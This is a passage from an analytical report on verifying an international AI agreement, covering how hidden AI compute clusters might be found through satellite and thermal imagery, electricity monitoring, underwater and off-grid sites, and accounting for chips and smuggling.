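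That is fast progress for a small research group, but the 46% doesn't measure the chance of finding a hidden site. Epoch AI learns about most data centers from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases, and only then looks at satellite images. It concentrates on the largest sites, mostly those that opened in 2024 or later, so its list is missing many sites that it hasn't looked for, as well as any that it couldn't find. Epoch AI warns that data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing, and most of the covert efforts in the earlier estimates would be below that size.

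Two of its discoveries came closer to a real search, although the team already knew from other sources roughly where to look. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, the team looked through images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, the team also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

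Watching a known site is much easier. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, takes weekly satellite images of 886 data center campuses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two examples of what such images can show. In April 2025, the builder of a planned 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in 2025, when xAI had permission for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

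The Federation of American Scientists is much less hopeful about finding unknown data centers. Its report covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and the Federation doubts that analysts could reliably pick out even these without knowing their locations, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Construction changes a site a lot, so it shows up well in a series of images, but a finished data center changes little from month to month, and a smaller one may be inside an existing building.

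Cost is probably not the main obstacle for a government. Commercial images cost between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Imaging all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost at least $144 million, and perhaps $3 billion at high resolution. Searchers could reduce this by using free, blurrier images to rule out empty land. Major powers also have their own satellites.

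The harder problem is that many buildings could be data centers, and many data centers are legitimate. The company Strider and the think tank SCSP counted more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024, according to George Washington University. Under an agreement, inspectors could cross the declared ones off their list. But Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center runs AI, so every undeclared one would remain suspect until someone checked it.

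For this reason, Baker and colleagues expect satellite and aerial images to help most when inspectors can also visit suspicious sites. The IAEA already routinely uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

### Clymer's image classifier

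Software could check far more satellite images than people can. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that judges from a satellite image whether a building is a data center. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this result to conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

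The sample is too small to support strong conclusions. A classifier that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time, so the four misses don't prove that small sites are undetectable. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might start to fail at 4 megawatts or at 9. The 10-megawatt figure mostly reflects which sites happened to be included.

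The perfect score for larger sites is weak evidence if there were only a few of them, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many there were. At the 95% confidence level, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% if there were 10 sites, but no higher than about 3% if there were 100.

They don't give a false-alarm rate either, which may matter more for a search. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, five of which contain hidden clusters. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms along with the five real sites. Analysts could dismiss many of these using sharper images, but inspectors could not visit all the rest. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce only 100 false alarms.

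Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than outside researchers. The figure also applies only to buildings that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide even a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it would be difficult.

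### How the cooling equipment changes with size

There is a physical reason to expect detection to get harder below 10 megawatts, which doesn't depend on Clymer's sample. Smaller clusters use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared typical designs with a US government survey of commercial buildings:

| H100-equivalents | Heat to remove | Typical outdoor equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
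|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large chiller plant | Cooling towers of any size: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, long boxes on a roof or concrete pad | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Small condensers beside a 12-meter container | Packaged air conditioners: 43% of buildings, with 58% of all floor space |

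The largest of these clusters would stand out because they need an unusual amount of cooling for the size of their buildings. An ordinary office needs roughly 100 watts of cooling per square meter. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents in a building of 2,000 square meters needs 5,000 watts per square meter, 50 times as much. The percentages alone don't explain why such a cluster would stand out, since cooling towers on smaller buildings are about as common as central chillers, and 3% of the about 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States is still more than 170,000.

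Real data centers can be more spread out. The Ajman site has a planned footprint of 100,000 square meters for 100 megawatts, and at that ratio a 10-megawatt building would have only ten times the cooling of an office the same size. The cooling equipment can also be compact. Each of the big fans in Omaha handles about 15 megawatts, so one would be more than enough for a 10-megawatt cluster. An analyst would probably be looking for a few smaller fans rather than the long rows that make the largest data centers obvious.

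A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about as much cooling as an ordinary building of 10,000 square meters. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have the same kind of chillers, so these would not draw an analyst's attention. For a cluster of 100, the outdoor units are like those on millions of shops and offices, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider no distinctive feature left to find. Drones and airplanes can take sharper pictures from an angle, but the pictures still show only the outside of the building, and the aircraft need access to the other country's airspace.

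Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, regardless of which chips a site uses. With recent servers, a 10-megawatt site contains 12,500 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. If the classifier's limit is 10 megawatts, the largest cluster it misses therefore grows as chips become more efficient.

### What thermal images add

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because so much heat is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching how a building's temperature changes. Chips that run and need cooling around the clock may keep the building within a narrow temperature range, whereas an office usually warms up in the morning and cools down at night.

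Thermal images work well for showing whether a facility is in use. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes an experiment in which analysts and students combined them with ordinary satellite images and concluded that a dormant North Korean nuclear reactor was probably operating again. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to learn when a data center has started up. In both cases, the analysts already knew which building to watch.

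Low resolution has seriously limited the use of thermal satellite images for searches. The thermal camera on Landsat 8, a US satellite with free images, has pixels 100 meters wide. A building of 2,000 square meters fills a fifth of one pixel. If the building were 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings, the pixel would be only about 2 degrees warmer, and a sunny parking lot could have the same effect. In March 2026, SatVu launched a much sharper thermal satellite, HotSat-2. Its images have a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, so the same building would cover about 160 pixels, though a 12-meter container would cover only two or three.

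A sharper image does not show whether heat comes from a data center, because bakeries, cold stores and many factories also run day and night. A cooling tower releases much of its heat as moist air, which is harder to see in infrared than a hot surface. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful details to be visible at a resolution of 3.5 meters but lists thermal images of working data centers as a subject for future research. Neither Wasil and colleagues nor Scher and Thiergart estimate the smallest data center that the method could find.

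Clouds block both visible-light and thermal images. Waiting a few weeks for a clear day matters little if a facility operates for years, except in regions that are cloudy most of the time. Cloud cover matters more if analysts need to catch a short stage of construction or compare day and night temperatures over many days. Radar satellites work through clouds and in the dark, but they record the shapes of objects, not their heat.

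### Data centers on the seabed

A data center under the sea would have no visible cooling equipment, and companies have already built small ones. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Scotland's Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020. The capsule used 240 kilowatts, enough for about 200 H100s. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander now operates commercial underwater data centers.

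In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser examined whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They estimate this would need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 capsules, each several times more powerful than Microsoft's. Power cables of that capacity already exist, and seawater makes cooling easier than on land.

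Repairs would be the main difficulty. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Many repairs involve unplugging or cleaning a network connection by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a state with ample resources could manage it, at great cost and with long delays, and that it would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than efficiency.

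This obstacle is less serious for research agents. Each copy of a model needs at most a few dozen chips, so a broken connection might stop one group of agents while the others keep working. Small experiments are also easier to restart than a training run that uses the whole cluster. The study's reasons for doubting underwater training therefore don't rule out underwater research, although broken chips would still accumulate until someone raised the capsule.

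Teague and colleagues considered three ways to detect such a cluster once it was running:

- **Heat.** Except in shallow, calm water, the warming at the surface would probably be too small to distinguish from natural variation, which is about 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins.
- **Sound.** Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a microphone in the water might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. A country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from shore, so the microphones would usually have to be inside it. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so a hum alone would not identify a data center. Underwater drones with sonar could produce a clear picture of the capsules, but they would need permission or risk being caught.
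- **Images.** Neither cameras nor radar on satellites can see a working capsule at a depth of 30 meters.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a cluster would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help find any that stop doing so. The capsules would also have to come from a limited number of shipyards that satellites can watch. But if a state had finished building before the agreement began, monitors would have to look for later maintenance trips or search older images and shipping records. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about a tenth as many capsules and leave fewer traces, but the study doesn't estimate how much harder it would be to find.

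Teague and colleagues think a cluster is more likely to be hidden underground or in an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed, mainly because building and maintaining one on the seabed is much harder.

### Underground construction

Satellite images have repeatedly revealed underground construction because digging moves a lot of earth. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial images to identify new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Governments can also detect underground construction with geophysical methods, such as measuring vibrations in the ground, and Scher and Thiergart suggest using these methods to look for data centers.

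The best-known success is Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, more than two years before enrichment began there, and American officials said they had followed the project for years. They probably also used other kinds of intelligence, so the case doesn't show what satellites could have found alone.

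Both places were in countries whose nuclear programs other governments already watched closely, and Lop Nur was a known test site. Finding an unknown tunnel in a large country is harder, and most new tunnels are for mines, railways, pipelines or ordinary military use. Images of digging also don't show what will go inside. New power lines or cooling equipment near the entrance might give an analyst a better idea, because an underground cluster still needs electricity and has to release its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the smallest underground cluster that geophysical methods could detect.

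## Finding data centers by their electricity use

A cluster of AI chips needs a lot of electricity wherever it is, and it needs almost as much at 3 a.m. as at noon. Few other customers use power this way, so inspectors could search meter readings as well as photographs for hidden clusters.

### A high load that hardly varies

Engineers measure how steady a customer's electricity demand is by the load factor, the average load divided by the peak load. A business open only during the day has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that runs around the clock has one close to 1. An owner who ran the chips for only half the day to look like an ordinary business would lose half of the cluster's computing.

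*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* applies this test to a cluster of 16 H100s, the size at which MIRI's draft would require registration. With a generous allowance for cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, so it would stand out on a home's meter. That draw would be less unusual for a commercial building, since about 943,000 of the 5.9 million in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. But most of those have uneven loads. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for the roughly 490,000 American buildings that use that much power, about 3,700 would look like a cluster. The true number is probably higher, because the sample was mostly university and public buildings, with few factories or cold stores.

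A cluster that shares a meter with a larger business is much harder to detect, because normal changes in the business's electricity use can hide the cluster's. Fewer businesses use enough electricity to hide a larger cluster. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States could hide 20,000 H100s, and inspectors could visit them all.

Faster meters can sometimes show what a data center is doing. In a large training run, the chips alternate between computing together and exchanging results, about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a way to detect this pattern using only simulated power data, with a meter taking at least two readings a second. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding anything, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against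 the most effective evasion strategy they tried, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a full day.

This method would be less useful for detecting research agents. Running agents is inference, which has no such rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues designed their method to ignore inference as an innocent activity. A cluster that mostly ran agents and small experiments could therefore go undetected.

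### Who can see the load

The local utility is best placed to find a hidden cluster. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which record electricity use every hour or quarter of an hour. Utilities already find hidden loads smaller than a 16-chip cluster. According to court filings, Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, to help them find cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. BC Hydro, the utility there, says its smart meters cut theft by more than 80%. It also compared the power entering each local line with the total on customers' meters to find stolen power. That comparison would not reveal a cluster whose operator paid for its electricity, so a utility would have to look for one deliberately.

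If a company were hiding the cluster, the host government could order utilities to look for it, and would have good reason to. A government hiding its own cluster would instead want utilities to keep quiet. A state-owned utility, such as China's State Grid, would presumably comply, and a private one might have to. Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data fairly readily because it is less sensitive than other intelligence, but a state that is cheating could alter the data before sharing it.

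Inspectors could avoid relying on the state's data by installing their own sealed meters, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest for declared data centers. Covering the whole United States would mean monitoring about 200,000 feeders, the lines that carry power from local substations to customers. If the detector on each feeder gave one false alarm a day, inspectors would get about 6 million a month.

The remaining option is a foreign intelligence service, which could steal grid data or secretly measure the grid, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. There is a precedent from 1958, when Charles Reeves of the CIA found a photograph of a power control room in a Soviet magazine. It showed a diagram of the Urals grid with the names and meters covered up. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Reeves spent months decoding it using technical journals, reports from former prisoners of war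 and photographs taken from balloons. He concluded that a secret uranium enrichment plant received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%. Pictures from a U-2 spy plane later showed that his estimate was about 10% too high.

But the CIA already knew where that plant was, and it used as much power as 770,000 to 1 million H100s. Other CIA analysts were trying to estimate the power use of atomic plants by subtracting ordinary consumption from a region's total generation. That approach can't find a small cluster. Even in Britain, the yearly estimate of power lost in distribution is uncertain by 0.15% to 0.3% of the electricity distributed. China uses about 1,200 gigawatts on average, so the same uncertainty there would be roughly 2 to 4 gigawatts, several times what the 500,000-chip project in *AI 2040* would need. A foreign intelligence service would need data from individual lines or customers.

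### How many other sites look similar

Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated how many data centers there are of different sizes. They counted the largest from technology companies' reports, checked the result against the industry's total electricity use, and used that to estimate the number of sites of 10 to 100 megawatts. For small sites they relied partly on industry lists, which imply between about 5,000 and 21,000 data centers. The table shows their 70% intervals, except in the 1-megawatt row, where Koopmanschap and Barten inferred limits from the other rows.

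| Steady load | H100-equivalents | Data centers worldwide, 2023 | Other sites with steady loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 100,000 | 110–225 | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |
| Above 10 MW | 10,000 | 335–1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants |
| Above 1 MW | 1,000 | 1,325–30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| Above 0.1 MW | 100 | 10,000–30,000 | Businesses with large refrigerators or telecom equipment |

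Pilz and Heim thought they had probably missed many company-owned and Chinese sites, and the industry has built much more since 2023. But once inspectors had crossed off the declared data centers, the main risk would be mistaking other steady loads for hidden data centers.

Cryptocurrency mines are the most similar to AI clusters, because they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night. The US government has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. An agreement could require their owners to register them as well.

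Koopmanschap and Barten think a steady load of 100 kilowatts wouldn't stand out, since the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers. That seems too pessimistic if the cluster has its own meter. Fewer than a million American commercial buildings average even 25 kilowatts, and only a small share of those have steady loads. Their conclusion is more convincing for clusters that share a meter, and for countries where inspectors can't see the meter readings.

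### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one hidden cluster is among 10,000 sites, and a test of electricity records catches 90% of hidden clusters but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sites. It will flag about 100 ordinary sites, and probably the hidden one too. The chance that any particular flagged site is the hidden cluster is then

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

A second test with the same accuracy would clear 99 of the 100 ordinary sites if its mistakes were independent of the first test's.

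| Tests a site must fail | Chance of catching the hidden cluster | Ordinary sites still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81% | 1 | 45% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra test also raises the chance of missing a hidden cluster. Inspectors who can make 100 visits might do better to skip the second test and visit every flagged site, because they would then miss 10% of hidden clusters instead of 19%. But in a search of a million buildings, as in the satellite example, they would need the second test.

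Koopmanschap and Barten suggest satellite images as the second test and treat them as independent of electricity records, but the two are probably only partly independent. A chip factory or cryptocurrency mine uses power steadily and also needs a lot of cooling equipment, so both tests could flag it. If images also flagged half of the 100 false alarms, 50 ordinary sites would remain, and a site flagged by both tests would have less than a 2% chance of being the hidden cluster. A better second test would produce different false alarms. For instance, inspectors could check whether a factory's output matches its electricity use.

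Utilities that inspect for electricity theft succeed much more often. In 2024 the Spanish company Endesa made about 428,000 inspections and found 71,000 cases, or one in every six visits. Hidden AI clusters would be much rarer than electricity theft, so treaty inspectors should expect far more wasted visits even if their test is just as good.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China has already tried to find hidden computing nationwide. In 2021, the government banned bitcoin mining, in which specialized computers run day and night to earn new coins. That June, Sichuan province ordered the closure of 26 projects that the power company State Grid had flagged. In September, China's national planning agency told officials to look for abnormal electricity use and to check large data centers in person.

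A lot of Bitcoin mining in China survived. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) estimates each country's share from the locations that miners report to mining pools, where they combine their work. Its estimate for China fell to zero in July and August 2021, jumped to 22.29% in September, and was still 21.11% the following January. The Centre doubts that miners could have rebuilt so much in a month and thinks many had probably kept going while temporarily disguising their locations, so the zero was misleading and the later figures are uncertain too.

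If the January figure is right and miners were using typical machines of the time, mining in China was still drawing roughly 2 to 3 gigawatts seven months after the ban, enough to power about 2 million H100s.

Besides using electricity records, investigators found miners through their internet traffic. In Jiangsu province, they looked for traffic to mining pools and found 4,502 addresses, where mining used an average of just 2.4 kilowatts each. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public bodies, universities or companies whose machines had been hijacked.

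A state hiding its own project would have some advantages over these miners. The miners were hiding from the government and the utility, which would both help a covert state project. Miners also have to stay in contact with a pool, while an AI cluster can work with little outside traffic. In other ways, hiding was easier for the miners. Their machines don't need fast connections to each other, so they could spread out over very small sites, and catching one miner didn't expose the rest. A state could lose the whole agreement if inspectors found one large cluster. The ban is therefore good evidence that small private sites can survive a determined search, but weak evidence about a large state project.

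One case from the same period comes closer to official concealment. Shen's *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* reports that a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former senior official in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for taking bribes and hiding a mining operation that used a tenth of the electricity used in the city of Fuzhou. The company involved had more than 160,000 machines at one point. At 1 to 3 kilowatts each, they would have drawn 160 to 500 megawatts, more than a cluster of 100,000 H100s. According to VOI's *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison For Illegal Operations*, prosecutors said that Xiao had ordered false statistical reports and changed how the electricity use was classified. A national government could surely do the same to hide a site from foreigners, since a local official could do it to hide one from Beijing.

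### Generating power on site

A cluster that generates its own power would not appear in grid records, but the generation leaves other traces. A 10-megawatt cluster running on diesel would burn about 60,000 liters a day, or two tanker trucks of fuel. Natural gas can arrive by pipeline, but the turbines are usually outdoors, where aerial photographs can show them, as they did at xAI's site in Memphis. Solar panels would cover 50 to 100 hectares and need large batteries for the night.

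Generating power on site also produces more heat. An engine or turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity releases the other 60% as heat. A 10-megawatt cluster and its generators would together give off about 25 megawatts of heat, two and a half times as much as a cluster that buys its power. A state that avoids the electricity records this way makes its cluster easier to find with thermal images.

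Nuclear reactors need no regular fuel deliveries, and navies already have compact ones. Scher and Thiergart put the power of naval reactors at up to the low hundreds of megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Published ratings sometimes count a reactor's heat, only about a third of which can become electricity, so one reactor might power a much smaller cluster than its rating suggests. On a smaller scale, a Russian barge with two ship-type reactors has supplied up to 70 megawatts to the Arctic town of Pevek since 2019, enough for 54,000 to 70,000 H100s.

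Only six countries operate nuclear-powered vessels, but they include the United States and China. A reactor would still need a lot of cooling water, and taking one from a submarine or ship would remove that vessel from a fleet that foreign navies watch closely. A new reactor would be less conspicuous, but it would require specialized factories and nuclear fuel.

Some factories and refineries already generate much of their own power. If one of them diverted 30 megawatts to a cluster, it would have to sell less electricity, make less of its product or burn more fuel. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* points out that such changes would appear in grid meters, monthly generation reports, production statistics and emissions data. But a government that is cheating controls most of those records. Some governments also now encourage data centers to supply their own power,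 which Koopmanschap and Barten warn could make off-grid sites seem normal.

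## Accounting for chips from factory to owner

Searching for hidden clusters works only if their buildings differ from the ones around them. Counting chips avoids that problem. If inspectors know how many AI chips exist and where most of them are, they can work out the maximum combined size of all hidden clusters, even if they never find one.

This is part of why Scher and Thiergart would track chips first and buildings second. Chips are also more directly tied than buildings to the activity an agreement regulates. In their scheme, inspectors locate each chip once, at the factory or at a site its owner declares, and then use cameras or a security device attached to the chip to make sure it stays there.

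### The path of a chip

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and a few others |
| Making the machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Fabrication, or printing circuits on silicon wafers | TSMC (Taiwan) for almost all advanced chips, SMIC for many Chinese ones |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory | Mostly TSMC |
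| Server assembly | Many companies, including Supermicro, Dell and Asus |
| Sale | Chip companies, server makers, distributors and resellers |
| Installation | Thousands of data centers |

Packaging is a good place to start a register of chips, because a few plants handle nearly every chip just as it becomes a finished product. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking from that point to work, because a state can't yet build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, and governments could halt production at the known factories if tracking failed.

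Chips have evaded controls even in the narrow part of the supply chain. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after a TSMC-made chip turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which was under US sanctions. After packaging, a chip may pass through several companies before anyone switches it on, and most known smuggling happens at this stage. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed requiring companies to notify the US government when a controlled chip is exported or changes owner.

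### What remains after the count

The chip balance is

most chips that could be hidden = chips made − chips located − chips retired.

Epoch AI's public data provide a first version of this accounting. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies that the data group together, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. These figures appear to count H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, because they match Epoch AI's other totals for that date.

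The 4.5 million is not yet the ceiling in the formula, because a chip's owner can be known when its location is not. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership, and a company based in one country may keep its chips in another. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This concentration makes owners easier to find, but each of these companies has many sites. Epoch AI's separate list of data centers accounted for only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. By December 2026, the list covered an estimated 46% of a larger world stock.

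Chips in transit also complicate the count. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its maker records the sale. That may be when the chip reaches a server assembler, and it can be months before the chip is installed. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year and installation takes two months, about 3 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents counted would be in warehouses, trucks and unfinished data centers.

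Subtracting one large number from another also magnifies small errors. Nuclear inspectors have this problem at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measurements are off by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them individually and check serial numbers, but a 1% error in the production total would still put the balance off by 202,000 H100-equivalents. Retired chips are another weak point. If inspectors accepted an owner's word that 5% of the stock had been scrapped, a million H100-equivalents could be removed from the accounts without anyone seeing them destroyed.

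The stock has grown a lot since these figures, and at 2.6-fold a year it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by December 2026. If Epoch AI could still trace 78% of it to particular companies, the untraced part would have grown from 4.5 million to about 11 million.

### Plan A's estimate of 98.5%

The AI Futures Project expects a determined verifier to do much better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports that the group thinks the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. The verifier would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers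 that states could declare.

No one has tested a search like this. The 98.5% seems to come from the group's forecast that China could secretly acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing. The missing 1.5% is just above the top of that range, so 98.5% is fairly cautious by the group's own estimate. Public records are much less complete, but governments could demand sales records and inspect buildings, which Epoch AI can't do.

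Astral Codex Ten describes the 1.5% as a share of China's computing, but in the forecast it is a share of the world's. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's stock was about 300,000 H100-equivalents. China had roughly 1.8 million, counting smuggled chips, so it would have to hide a sixth of its stock. That would be much harder than hiding 1.5% of its stock, but the hidden project would be about eleven times larger.

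A fixed percentage of a growing total allows more hidden chips every year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives an earlier total, published in January. *AI 2040* provides the last row.

| World stock, in H100-equivalents | When | 1.5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | Data published in January 2026 | 225,000 |
| 20.2 million | End of 2025 | 303,000 |
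| 50 million | December 2026, extrapolated | 750,000 |
| 200 million | Start of 2029 in *AI 2040* | 3 million |

The largest covert effort in the earlier estimates needed 420,000 H100-equivalents to work at half its rival's pace despite a strong bottleneck. A 1.5% error in counting the 2026 stock would already be enough to hide that many. To rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents by counting alone, inspectors would have to locate 99.98% of today's stock, or 99.995% of the stock in 2029.

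### What smuggling to China shows about leaks

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best available evidence of how people get chips past a control system. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share expected to be missed under Plan A.

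Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways. The first started from indictments and news reports of chips leaving legal channels, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised this to about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each sold, and gave about 700,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, but the answer depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter comes to light, with a range from 10% to 80%.

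Nearly 90% of the known total comes from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accused several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth reaching China, though other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of the chips got there.

The other case shows how a chip balance works. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Because most of the missing chips are thought to be newer models, Epoch AI counts them as 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap doesn't show where they went. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang might hang on as CEO*, describes mounting evidence that Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies, but says it may have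 given them access to chips in Malaysia instead of moving the chips to China.

More cases emerged later in 2026. In September, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three likely routes into China, including purchases by universities. In October, US authorities arrested a California man accused of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa, 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*). In November, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that a center under American sanctions was still obtaining Nvidia hardware.

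According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), researchers have also found signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. A verifier could use such traces to detect that a developer had used chips missing from its declared stock, but not to locate them, since the developer might have rented them abroad. A covert project would also probably never release a model to examine.

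Smuggling is an imperfect guide to what would happen under an agreement. Export controls have had no international register and few inspections, so a serious tracking system should lose track of fewer chips. But smugglers have been private businesses, and a government would have more money and would control its own customs records. Journalists can also count smuggled chips more easily than they could count those in a secret state program, because selling the restricted chips is legal inside China and many sellers advertise openly.

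Smuggling also weakens the method Plan A relies on to account for the last few percent of chips. Customer records show where a chip was sold, but smugglers try to make those records wrong. Inspecting buyers helps only if the inspectors are hard to fool. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress describes smugglers deceiving inspectors who had announced their visits in advance.

### Chips made in China

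A foreign verifier could account for chips made by TSMC by comparing the records of several companies in different countries. When Huawei designs a chip and SMIC makes it, most of the records are in China, and outsiders have to estimate production from factory equipment, financial reports and leaks. Suppose Chinese factories made 500,000 H100-equivalents a year and foreign estimates were 20% too low. After three years, the estimates would have missed 300,000 H100-equivalents, even if no chips had been smuggled.

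High-bandwidth memory offers a partial check, because three foreign companies have supplied nearly all of it. If inspectors know how much China imported, they can estimate how many AI chips it could have made. But this check would miss any memory imported before reliable records began, and it will become less useful as Chinese companies make more of their own.

Chinese chips have so far been less powerful than American ones. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors tighter controls, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap will grow to seventeen times by 2027. A hidden cluster of Huawei chips would therefore need more chips, and probably more electricity, than an equally fast cluster of Nvidia chips. An agreement could put inspectors in Chinese factories, as Plan A proposes,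 but they could count only the chips made after they arrived. For earlier chips, they would need the factories' own records, which a cheating state could have altered.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

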